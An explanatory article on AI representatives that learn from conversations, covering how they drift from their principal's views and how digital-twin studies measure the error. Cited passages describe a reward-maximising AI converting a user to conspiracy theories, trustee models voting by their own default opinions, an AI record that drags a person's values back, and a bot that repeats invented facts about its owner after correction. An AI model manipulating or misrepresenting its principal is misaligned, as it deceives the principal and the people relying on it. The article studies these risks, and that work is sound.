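# AI Representatives That Learn From Every Conversation: How They Drift From a Person's Views and How to Detect It

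## What a continuously learning AI representative is

An AI representative is an AI system that speaks or acts for one person, its principal. Anyone else who talks with it is an interlocutor, whether an employee, a customer, a stranger on a website or another person's AI agent. Some representatives answer only from material the principal supplied. A continuously learning one also updates itself from its conversations.

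People's projects and opinions change, so a representative that never changes soon gives outdated answers. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avatar Intelligence*, a position paper on personal agents, that a system cannot represent someone across tasks and over time without learning from ongoing interactions. They also list drift as a typical risk of this adaptation, meaning that the representative may change in ways the person it represents has not.

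### Representatives in use

Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, sends many people who want his advice to Lennybot, a chatbot that answers in his manner and a voice much like his. It has about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). When the reporter called it about an imaginary company selling peanut brittle for children, the bot replied that her real customers were the parents. Rachitsky built it with tools from Delphi, a company he now advises.

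Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built an AI representative of himself with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He gave it podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He first used it to help with drafts, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try out ideas on it before bringing them to him. Social Media Today, citing the Financial Times, reported in April 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg was developing something similar for Meta's staff.

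Sentience, an app that launched to the public in March 2026, can read its owner's email, calendars, notes and past ChatGPT conversations with permission, and can record the screen and calls. It uses this material to write an "About You" profile and a description of the owner's tone, both of which the owner can edit. The owner can also share a link to a public version that answers other people without waiting for approval, and can read those chats. A reporter tried the app for a week for Fast Company Middle East's *I met my AI twin—and now I'm in an existential crisis*.

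Much of this traffic concerns facts. One investor in Sentience, writing in Digital Native's *Bicycles for the Mind*, imagines his brother asking the bot when his flight lands. A view is a position, value or preference of the principal. The public bot of Sentience's founder talked to the Fast Company reporter about the afterlife and immigration, although it declined to reveal how he had voted. Such views are harder for other people to check than a flight time, because hardly anyone but the founder knows what he thinks about the afterlife.

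### Whose words get in

How much someone can change a representative by talking to it depends on its update rule, the procedure that determines what a conversation can change and by how much. The makers describe much of their update rules on their help pages.

Delphi builds each chatbot from content that the owner uploads and, according to its FAQ, stores that content in a private index. Visitors' conversations enter in two ways. If a visitor logs in, the system uses their past exchanges to tailor later replies to them. The owner can also open any chat, rewrite a reply and save the new wording, which then becomes training data. Delphi's guide to this feature recommends revising at least three replies a week. Neither document mentions a way for one visitor's remarks to change the answers another visitor gets without the owner stepping in. On this description, Lennybot's hundred daily conversations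 do not automatically change its record of Rachitsky's opinions, although a returning visitor's history could still affect the replies that visitor gets. Coachvox, which makes chatbots for coaches, also relies on the creator's review. According to its *FAQs*, the software turns uploaded documents into pairs of prompts and answers, and the creator can add more pairs while reviewing clients' chats.

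The messaging app Personal AI works differently. In a playbook for its users, Personal AI (2023) announced that every message the owner sends to someone would train the owner's AI, and that the AI would also learn from which of its suggested replies the owner chooses. But people write such messages to please or placate a particular person, and the AI drafts the suggested replies itself. The playbook is less clear about whether the AI also learns from what other people write. It describes a message as something the owner receives, normally from others, and lists opinions among the kinds of message that the system stores. A later description, Personal AI's *Your MEMORY*, adds that owners can review, edit and delete stored memories.

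Sentience promised at its launch that each model "learns how its user thinks" over time. Neither the launch statement nor the Fast Company test shows whether the model learns from chats with its public version. Other people's words get in anyway, because an inbox consists largely of what others wrote. Allaire's corpus of internal communications raises the same issue if it includes his colleagues' messages. When a company builds a bot for its own staff, there is no product manual where an outsider could check whether the bot learns from employees' chats.

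*Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype of a text-based representative that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It regularly takes in conversation logs, along with vital signs and activity data from wearable devices, and uses them to keep revising its record of the person's experiences, traits and social contacts.

The risk depends on these differences. If the owner must make or approve every lasting change, other people who talk with the representative can do little to alter it, and the more likely problem is that the owner stops maintaining it. If the system saves and summarises conversations by itself, anyone who talks with it might change what it tells the next person. Help pages go out of date, so anyone who runs such a system should check its current settings rather than rely on a description from 2023 or 2025.

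### Model, memory and training

Each of these products is built on a base model, a general language model with nothing about the principal added yet. Given some text, the model computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The system draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. These stay fixed in ordinary use, so the base model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

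Anything personal therefore has to reach the answer through the weights or through the input text. In shorthand, an answer is a draw from

*P*<sub>w</sub>(answer | instructions, profile, retrieved memories, conversation so far)

where *w* stands for the weights and everything to the right of the bar is input text. For a conversation to affect later ones, it has to change *w* or something to the right of the bar.

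The memory store is text that the system saves outside the model and adds to the input in later conversations. The store soon grows too large to include in full, so a retrieval step picks the passages that seem relevant to the question. Sentience's founder told Fast Company Middle East that it ranks memories by significance, uniqueness, recency and matching keywords. Coll and colleagues' prototype uses decay functions, which lower a memory's priority as it ages. A view can therefore be recorded correctly in the store and still not affect an answer, because the retrieval step did not pick it.

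During consolidation, the system summarises stored conversations into a shorter profile or set of notes. Raycast, which makes a desktop assistant, describes a simple version in its manual. Every few hours, the software sends the recent chats and the current memory to a language model, which condenses them into an updated summary. Each summary is therefore partly a summary of the previous one.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples, such as questions paired with the principal's answers, until it tends to give such answers without a reminder in its input. Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. LoRA is the best-known method. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram describe training adapters for individual teams, aiming for a model that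 keeps learning from the team's documents and interactions.

Product pages use the word "training" loosely. Delphi calls an edited reply training data, but the edit may only go into a text index, without changing the model's weights. The difference matters to anyone who later has to undo a change, because a person can't read an opinion directly from weights as they can from stored text.

### One conversation, followed through

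Suppose, as an invented example, that the head of a firm thinks staff should come to the office three days a week, and her representative has that view on file. An employee writes to the representative that the support team finds three days too many, and adds that she seemed to be moving towards two at the last meeting, though she was not. The system retrieves a passage on office attendance and places it in the input with her profile and the employee's message. The base model replies courteously that there is a good case for two days and that she is open to it. If the system keeps nothing from the exchange, only that employee is misinformed.

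If it does keep something, the most direct trace is a saved memory. A saving step looks through the chat for statements worth keeping and writes a line to the store, perhaps "open to two office days". Makers differ in what they let this step save. According to Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?*, the company's assistant saves only what the user states explicitly, not inferences. That rule would not keep out the employee's claim about the meeting, which was explicit but false and came from someone other than the principal. It would help to store each memory's provenance, a record of who made the original statement and when. Without it, the line looks just like one the principal dictated herself.

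A few hours later, consolidation can rewrite the profile. The system summarises the day's chats together with the old profile, and "three days in the office" becomes "favours a flexible policy of two to three days". The new wording then goes into the input for conversations with people who have never met the support team, and the chat it came from may no longer be attached.

The conversation can also change model weights. The representative's next fine-tuning may include the log, which would make the softer position more probable even with an empty memory store. The log may also reach the company that develops the base model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations when users allow it. Mistral AI warns customers on its Free, Pro, Student and Team plans that prompts containing memories may be used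 for training unless they opt out, so a single chat can change both the memory store and the weights. One conversation among a large provider's millions will hardly shift a base model's answers about office attendance, but a few dozen like it might shift a single representative's answers if its fine-tuning set is small.

### Drift, and three things that resemble it

Drift is a change in the representative's expressed views that does not reflect a change in the principal's own views. In the invented case, the representative used to answer "three days" and now answers "two or three", while its principal still thinks three. A change is not drift if the principal makes it deliberately to correct an answer that was wrong all along, even though her own view stayed the same.

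An initial copy can be wrong before its first conversation. The profile that Sentience compiled for the Fast Company reporter included a Girl Scout troop that the reporter had supposedly started, a forthcoming book and an appearance on a billboard in Times Square. The software had found all three in emails and attributed them to the wrong person. When the reporter asked the bot about the reporter's own beliefs about the afterlife, its answer mentioned an upbringing "with some exposure to the idea", for which it had no source. Such errors can persist even after someone points them out. The private bot acknowledged in chat that no document showed the reporter founding the troop, yet the public version repeated the story.

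A representative's answers vary at random because the model samples its words. Suppose an unchanged representative answers "three days" in 70% of attempts and "it depends on the team" in the other 30%. One answer from January and one from March will then differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so comparing single answers would often suggest a change that hasn't happened. Drift would be a shift in the proportions, say from 70% to 40%, and detecting it requires asking the question many times. The conditions also have to match, because they can cause differences that are neither drift nor chance. For example, the reporter's public bot was vaguer about the afterlife than the private one, probably because Sentience holds the public version to stricter guidelines.

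A representative becomes stale when the principal's views change and its own do not. For example, the head of a firm might decide that everyone should come in four days a week instead of three. If she tells her board but uploads nothing, the representative will keep answering "three", as she set it up to do. Systems that learn only from uploads are the most prone to staleness. Delphi lets owners add content whenever they like, but they have to notice for themselves that an opinion has changed.

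On a given day all four can look the same. Suppose the principal wants three days and an employee has just had the answer "two" from her representative. Any of these histories would produce that:

| | Principal's view at the start | Principal's view now | Representative's usual answer at the start | Representative's usual answer now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | three | three | three | two |
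| Wrong initial copy | three | three | two | two |
| Random variation | three | three | three | three (this answer was a stray) |
| Staleness | two | three | two | two |

The employee sees only the principal's current view and one answer from the representative. To tell the rows apart, someone must have recorded the principal's view at the start and asked the representative the same question several times, both then and now.

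## Choosing which of the person's views it must stay faithful to

Checking a representative for drift means comparing its answers with the principal's views, which may have changed since the last check. The comparison could use the baseline, which is the dated record of what she thought when she set the representative up. It could instead use what she thinks today, or what she would think if she were better informed and had time to reflect.

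A person's earlier and later views can conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant must either discard an instruction she gave for just this situation or overrule what she is asking for now. Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal rules for weighing a person's earlier and later preferences. Every rule either favoured influencing the person in undesirable ways or was so cautious that it prevented the AI from acting at all in many settings.

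A representative usually has a narrower job than Alice's assistant. When a stranger asks what the principal thinks, there can be a correct answer even if nobody knows what would be best for the principal.

### Rent control in January and June

Suppose a city councillor supports rent control in January, and her new AI representative answers accordingly. By June she may have changed her mind, and its answers may have changed too.

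| Situation in June | Faithful to her January record? | Faithful to her view in June? | Faithful to her view after reflection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She and the representative both still support rent control | yes | yes | only if reflection would lead her to support it |
| She still supports it, but the representative now opposes it | no | no | only if reflection would lead her to oppose it |
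| She now opposes it, but the representative still supports it | yes | no | only if reflection would lead her to support it |
| She and the representative both now oppose it | no | yes | only if reflection would lead her to oppose it |

The second row shows drift and the third shows staleness. In the fourth, a representative that kept up with the councillor's views fails if it is judged against her January record. The entries in the last column depend only on the representative's answer, so the councillor's stated opinion matters there only as a clue to what she would think after reflection.

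The best default is the person's current view. A tenant who asks a councillor's representative about rent control wants to know where she stands now, and she will have to answer for whatever it tells him. The operator still needs the baseline to tell whether a mismatch arose because the representative drifted or because the councillor changed her mind. The operator should restore the old answer in the first case and replace it with her new view in the second.

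The order of the changes also matters. If the representative began opposing rent control in March and the councillor did so only in May, it misrepresented her for two months, even though a check in June would show that they agree. They can also both change and still disagree. She might now want rent limits only in older buildings while the representative opposes all limits, a position that matches neither the January record nor her current view.

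A person's current views can be somewhat indefinite. People sometimes answer the same question differently a few weeks apart without having changed their minds, so an operator also needs to know the principal's test–retest agreement. A principal can also choose to keep the representative to her views as of a fixed date. Before a long negotiation, for example, the councillor might tell her representative to keep to her opening position for a month, whatever the other side argues. This is the same request Alice made, and the councillor should say in advance how she can cancel the instruction.

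### The same words or the same outcome

Choosing a date leaves open how closely the representative has to match her. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose a formal answer for groups that decide through a mechanism, such as a mediator who drafts a compromise.

They first consider a clone, an AI that would make every possible remark with the same probability as the person in every situation. As a test this is too strict, because much of a person's phrasing makes no difference to the decision. Comparing remarks one at a time can also miss something, because small differences may compound over several rounds. Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare how good the final outcome is for the participants:

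discrepancy = max<sub>*τ*, *Q*</sub> *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π*<sub>human</sub>, *τ*], E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π*<sub>AI</sub>, *τ*] )

Here *π*<sub>human</sub> is how the people behave when they take part themselves, and *π*<sub>AI</sub> is the behaviour when AI representatives replace some or all of them. The mechanism *τ* turns that behaviour into an outcome *ω*, and *Q*(*ω*) gives its payoff to each participant. *L* measures the distance between the two sets of expected payoffs, and the maximum is the largest such distance across the mechanisms and payoff functions considered. A perfect representative scores zero. On a housing panel, the councillor's representative could be much blunter than she is and still score zero, as long as the expected payoffs stayed the same.

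*Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating group deliberation to AI agents, paraphrases the condition as reaching the same collective outcome the person would have reached. The formula is slightly looser than this paraphrase, since two different policies with equal payoffs would also satisfy it.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this on data from 2,290 people in the UK. In groups of three to five, participants wrote opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a consensus statement, each participant wrote a critique, and the model revised the draft. The researchers then replaced one or all of the critiques with critiques written by versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Versions fine-tuned on other participants' critiques caused little or no loss in estimated payoffs, while untuned versions caused a significant loss. However, the participants still wrote their own opinions,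 and a model, not the participants, estimated the payoffs.

The experiment also showed a weakness of judging a representative by outcomes. The mediating model tended to disregard outlying critiques. When another model judged the revised statements, replacing one participant's critique made only a modest difference, whichever version wrote the replacement. So in a group of five, a representative might state the opposite of its principal's view and barely affect the result. Testing the representative under many mechanisms and taking the worst case could expose this, but the experiment used only one.

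Most of a representative's conversations lead to no group decision. When the tenant asks where the councillor stands, an operator has to compare the stated positions but can ignore differences of style. The formula also doesn't specify which date's preferences to use. Its payoffs depend on preferences, so January's could give a different result from June's.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a similar dispute about whether elected representatives should be delegates, who act as their constituents would, or trustees, who follow their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, arguing that a representative betrays them if he gives up his judgement in favour of their opinion.

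*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI and connects the trustee with Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would value if they knew more, reasoned better and could think for longer. A trustee is thus a practical attempt at the reflective target.

For their experiment they had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional American voters. Four language models then voted for these people on policies without expert agreement, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five topics with a strong expert consensus, including vaccination and carbon emissions. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good "yes" and "no" would each be for that voter and chose the higher total. One version of the trustee scored each option from 0 to 100 in six successive five-year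 periods and added the scores:

*U* = *u*<sub>0</sub> + *d u*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sup>2</sup>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sup>5</sup>*u*<sub>5</sub>

When *d* is close to 1, distant years count almost as much as the next five. The other version used a weighted average of a short-term and a long-term score. The researchers also prompted each model without a voter profile and called its answer the default.

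On the contested policies, trustees weighted to the long term voted more like the model itself:

| Votes on contested policies that matched the model's default | Delegate | Trustee weighted to the long term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
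| Profiles earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Profiles earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The models favoured more immigration by default, and average support for it rose from 59% to 92%. People whose politics differ most from the model's therefore have the most to lose from being represented by a trustee.

On the consensus topics, trustee votes generally came closer to the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, agreeing with the experts less often as a trustee, apparently because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food varied with the wording. Every model's default already agreed with the experts on these topics, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned better about the voters' interests or just moved towards the model's own opinion, as they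 did on the contested policies. Since the voters were fictional, nobody could ask them whether the delegate had guessed right or whether they would have accepted the trustee's choice.

The case for a trustee is still good when the principal is misinformed. Suppose the councillor supports rent control because she believes it won't reduce building, and her representative has strong evidence that it will in her city. A delegate would keep defending rent control, even though she might drop it if she read the evidence. She may care more about housing people than about this way of doing it.

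But a better policy isn't necessarily her policy. *Work Agents* (2026), writing about AI copies of professionals, distinguishes competence (the quality of the work) from personal fidelity (whose judgement the system represents). *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that the better a system imitates someone, the more readily others assume that person endorses its output, even if she never did so on reflection. Burke's electors could see where he disagreed with them because he spoke under his own name, but an AI trustee that opposes rent control in the councillor's voice hides its disagreement with her.

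For these reasons, a representative should speak to others as a delegate and act as a trustee only when advising its principal in private. It can show the councillor the evidence on building, and if she changes her mind, it should change its public answer to match.

Even a delegate needs some judgement, because people will ask about matters the principal has never addressed. *Work Agents* recommends testing such a system on cases that were kept out of its training material and that the principal decided using comparable information. The councillor can confirm or reject a prediction of what she would say today, but nobody can check a prediction of what she would say after ideal reflection.

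### How an old record can hold a person back

A principal may also use her representative herself, to draft speeches or think through a problem, and it may then feed her old views back to her. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this effect for personal assistants. Without its terms for social influence and random exploration, the model is:

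*V*(*t*+1) = *V*(*t*) + *α*[*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)] + *w*[*E*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)]

*M*(*t*+1) = (1 − *λ*)*M*(*t*) + *λV*(*t*)

*V* is the person's values, *M* is the AI's record of them, and *E* is the values that would suit her present circumstances. The weight *w* sets how quickly she learns from those circumstances, and *λ* sets how quickly the AI updates its record. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures influence, or how strongly the AI pulls her values towards *M*.

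*M* is an average of her past values, weighted towards recent ones. It lags behind her while she is changing, so the *α* term pulls her back towards her earlier values. If her circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, both lags become constant. *M* trails her by *v*/*λ*, and she trails her circumstances by (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*). Without the AI, she would trail them by only *v*/*w*.

With the paper's default values (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002), the AI doubles her lag from 0.04 to 0.08. Raising *λ* to 0.5 reduces the lag to 0.048, because the record is then nearly up to date and contains little old material to pull her towards. In simulations of a sudden change, recovery times rose sharply when *α* was above 0.25 and *λ* was below 0.1.

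The person may not notice the problem. In the model, the probability that a person uses the AI falls as its record departs from their values, and equals exp(−5 × distance²) at the default setting. In the example, the record trails her values by 0.02, so she would still use the AI 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the person and the AI agree closely while both fall behind.

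These results come from equations rather than observations of people. The model also assumes that *E* is the right direction of change, so holding on to old values always counts as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to them could sometimes protect people against harmful shifts, such as the erosion of human rights. They add that rapid updating may make a real system oscillate.

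Their remedy of faster learning has a further limit for a representative that learns from every conversation. In the model, *M* learns only from the principal. Suppose instead that a share *q* of what it learns comes from interlocutors whose average position is *X*, while the principal stays at *V*. The record then settles at (1 − *q*)*V* + *qX*, whatever the value of *λ*. Faster learning only brings it there sooner, so a high learning rate helps against staleness when the new material comes from the principal but speeds up drift when it comes from other people.

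### When the principal follows the representative

In the rent control example, the representative changed its position in March and the councillor changed hers in May. Suppose she changed hers because she had been reading its drafts. Their agreement in June is then no evidence that the representative learned her views, because she got them from its drafts.

Training on the principal's approval could encourage this. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the step that converts him scores −100. Once he believes the theories he wants more, so each later step scores +100. A system that maximises the total score will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps. Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids that, but if he already believes the theories at the start, the best policy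 is then to keep him believing them.

Some evidence suggests that people look to AI for values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One of their categories was the potential for distorted value judgements, where a user hands moral judgement over to the AI. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In moderate and severe cases, users typically asked the AI to judge their own behaviour or people in their lives, and seldom challenged the answers.

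Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which such a distortion had actually occurred. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. They analysed each conversation in isolation, covered only one company's service, and report that their classifiers and summaries sometimes made mistakes. Their subjects were talking to a general assistant, so the study can't show whether a representative that speaks in the principal's own style would influence her more, or whether she would notice sooner when it misrepresents her.

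As causal evidence, Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. A principal's approval isn't a reliable safeguard either. In a separate sample, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

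The simplest precaution is to ask the principal for her view before she sees the representative's answer, and to record the date of each. If the record shows that the representative's view changed before hers did, the operator shouldn't automatically reset it to her old position, because she may have read its arguments and found them convincing. The operator should show her the sequence of events and then ask what she thinks now.

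### When nobody can ask the principal

If the councillor dies, only her recorded views remain. The target becomes the baseline plus any later changes she confirmed. Because she can no longer change her mind, any further change in the views the representative attributes to her is a failure unless it corrects an error in the record. The operator should stop the representative from learning new views from conversations.

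Even an accurate record will cover less and less of what people ask. Suppose a new rent control bill appears five years after her death. The representative can report that she supported rent control in January 2026 and give her reasons. Any answer about whether she would have supported this bill is a guess, and her party or her family may have a stake in it. The representative should decline such questions or clearly label its answer as an inference, not her endorsement.

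Loss of capacity is harder because the principal may still express wishes, some of which may contradict the record. A councillor with dementia might object to a representative that she once wanted to keep running. As with Alice, an earlier instruction conflicts with a present request, but the councillor may no longer be able to weigh the two. The law may give someone else authority over such decisions. While she is well, she can also name who may change or switch off the representative and state how much her later objections should count. If she left no such instructions, the cautious course is to stop the representative from speaking as her and let it only quote what she said, with the dates.

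## Recording the person's views and measuring the starting error

To tell drift from a poor initial copy, the operator needs dated answers from both the councillor and her representative at the start. The operator should keep the answer to each question, not just the total number that match, because changes can cancel out. For example, the representative might match her on 70 of 100 questions in both January and June, even though it stopped giving her position on rent control and an edit corrected its answer on parking.

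The starting error is the mismatch between her answers and the representative's on the first day. Some error is unavoidable. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of AI copies of survey respondents, describes every such copy as lossy by design because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Most evidence about the size of the error comes from research on digital twins, here meaning language models that use information about one person to predict their answers to new questions.

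### What to record

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of record. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives, work, health, money and politics. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running questionnaire on American life and attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

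The researchers gave a language model one kind of record about each person and had it predict that person's GSS answers. They withheld the answer to each question it had to predict. These are the results from a 2026 revision of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5:

| Record given to the model | Predictions matching the person's first answers | Predictions matching the answers two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
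| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| A paragraph of self-description | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% | 70.7% |

The self-descriptions were almost useless. Predicting the most common answer for everybody would have scored 59.3%. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a principal's short summary of herself. Participants wrote these paragraphs as if introducing themselves to a stranger, so a profile that lists actual positions would probably do better.

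A long interview collects reasons and background well but can miss many opinions. Park and colleagues had a model search 200 participants' interview transcripts for answers to the GSS questions. It found stated or implied answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but to only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes and 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. Longer interviews of the same kind would not help much, since randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the *Habermolt* paper, longer profiles likewise did not produce more distinctive opinions.

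The interviewer doesn't have to be especially skilful either. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned homeowners to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions or to a fixed list of questions on the same topics. The AI interviewer got longer and deeper answers about buying windows and doors, but digital twins built from its interviews predicted people's reactions to advertisements no better than twins built from the fixed questions. Both predicted better than twins that had only demographic information. For a principal with limited time, a written list of questions on the right topics is a reasonable substitute for a long conversation.

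The operator can repeat a questionnaire in the same words a year later, but its fixed answer options can misstate a person's views. A councillor who wants rent limits only in older buildings, for example, has to tick "support" or "oppose", and the representative will learn the wrong position from either answer. Each question should therefore leave room for conditions and a sentence of reasons.

Past writing is easy to collect and usually dated, but it covers what the person chose to say in public, to a particular audience. The councillor's staff may also have written parts of her speeches. Old texts are a good source of positions to ask her about, but a position should enter the baseline only after she confirms that she still holds it.

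Observed decisions show what a person does when something is at stake. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) built short profiles from people's answers to privacy surveys and had a model revise each one until it reproduced that person's known answers. Profiles built on questions about behaviour predicted practical decisions better, and accuracy reached 87% for data-sharing decisions in one dataset. But a decision doesn't show why the person made it. The councillor may have voted for a housing bill she disliked because a colleague promised to support her on transport.

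The best record therefore combines interviews with survey answers. In Park and colleagues' test, interviews did better on work, religion and well-being, while survey answers did better on attitudes. Using both gave the highest accuracy in every section of the General Social Survey (GSS).

### What "85% accurate" means

Park and colleagues' study is best known for a figure of 85%, from an earlier analysis that used the model GPT-4o. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of people, points out, the twins did not get 85% of the answers right. The figure is a normalised accuracy, which allows for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers:

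normalised accuracy = (share of answers the twin gets right) / (share of answers the person repeats later)

Normalised accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's test–retest agreement. In the revised paper, participants repeated 79.5% of their GSS answers after two weeks and the interview twins got 69.4% right, so the normalised accuracy is 69.4 / 79.5 = 0.87. With GPT-4o the twins got 65.6% right, which gives 0.82. The published figures are slightly higher, at 0.88 and 0.83, probably because they average each person's own ratio. These scores cover the 150 questions left after the researchers removed 27 that the interview had asked in nearly the same words.

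The ratio makes a twin look more personal than it is. Guessing the most common answer for everyone scores 59.3 / 79.5 = 0.75 without any knowledge of the individual. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between that guess and the person's own consistency the twin covers:

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

So a two-hour interview gets the twin about halfway. Adding the survey answers raises this to 0.67.

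Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1, so a score of 1 doesn't mean the model is perfect. If a person answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, two of her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18, even though its predictions don't show that her answers vary. Operators should keep both raw percentages and treat the ratio as a summary.

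### Less favourable results

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Twins built from these answers averaged 71.7% accuracy on 17 tasks, or 88% of the participants' test–retest accuracy. This seems similar to Park and colleagues' result, but the initial tests did not include twins given only demographic information.

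Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article, and put the same questions to their twins. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin's answer of 6 scores 0.83 if the person answered 5.

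| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in the person's record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins more than 500 answers about a person, instead of 14 demographic facts, improved accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that was not statistically significant. The full record clearly helped them predict who would answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation of 0.2 is still weak, about as large as the correlation between height and intelligence.

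### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. The first method tends to produce higher correlations. Nearly everyone rates honesty above rudeness, so a model that gives everyone the same answers can still correlate well with each person across questions, even though its correlation across people would be no better than chance.

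An operator has only one principal, so it can't correlate across people. It can instead ask the base model the same questions without her profile and check whether the representative's answers are closer to the base model's or to hers. Park and colleagues ran this check on 200 participants. Twins given only demographic information agreed with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with that model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

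The benefit of interviews in Park and colleagues' study stayed about the same with a better model. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the interview twins' scores from 65.6% to 69.4% and the demographic twins' scores from 56.2% to 60.4%, so the interview twins still led by about nine points.

The most likely explanation is how closely the record matched the test. Deng and colleagues object that Park's interviews covered many of the same subjects as the GSS, so some of the gain may come from related information rather than a general understanding of the person. Park and colleagues' data give this some support. In a trial with GPT-4o on 100 participants, survey twins scored 64% when the researchers withheld only the question being predicted, and 60% when they withheld the whole block of related questions. Peng and colleagues' twins had to use personality tests to predict answers on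 subjects such as hiring algorithms, and the record often contained nothing closely related. Deng and colleagues found that adding a person's response to just one similar task improved predictions of that person's ratings.

This overlap is a reason to record the principal's views on the subjects people will raise with the representative, though it is a flaw in a research twin that has to predict everything.

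Choices with consequences are harder to predict than opinions, so a representative that states the councillor's opinions well may still agree to bargains she would refuse. In Park and colleagues' economic games, participants decided how much money to keep or share. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with interviews and surveys missed by 0.29, demographic twins by 0.27, and a prediction of the average choice for everyone by 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Deng and colleagues saw a related problem with advertisements. People often reacted to them quickly and intuitively, while their twins reasoned more deliberately.

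All these tests used questionnaires or set tasks, not open conversation with people who argue back. Several of Park's co-authors have a stake in Simile, a company that sells such simulations, although the study's design and data collection predate the company. A published average can't replace measuring the particular representative's own error.

### How quickly a record ages

Park and colleagues' two survey rounds measure ageing over the shortest interval, two weeks. Predictions from the interviews lost 0.9 points when scored against the later answers, and predictions from the survey answers lost 1.6. Few people change their politics in two weeks, so it is more likely that answers given in the same round share a mood or a passing interpretation of the questions. If so, scoring a representative against the same session that supplied its record makes the starting error look too small.

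There is little evidence for longer periods. Fawaz and colleagues found that profiles built from one privacy survey could reproduce the overall pattern of answers in an independent survey a few years apart, but the match was worse when the surveys were nearly a decade apart. Each survey sampled different people, so the result describes a population and can't show how quickly one person's record goes out of date. Privacy is also a subject where technology changes the questions themselves.

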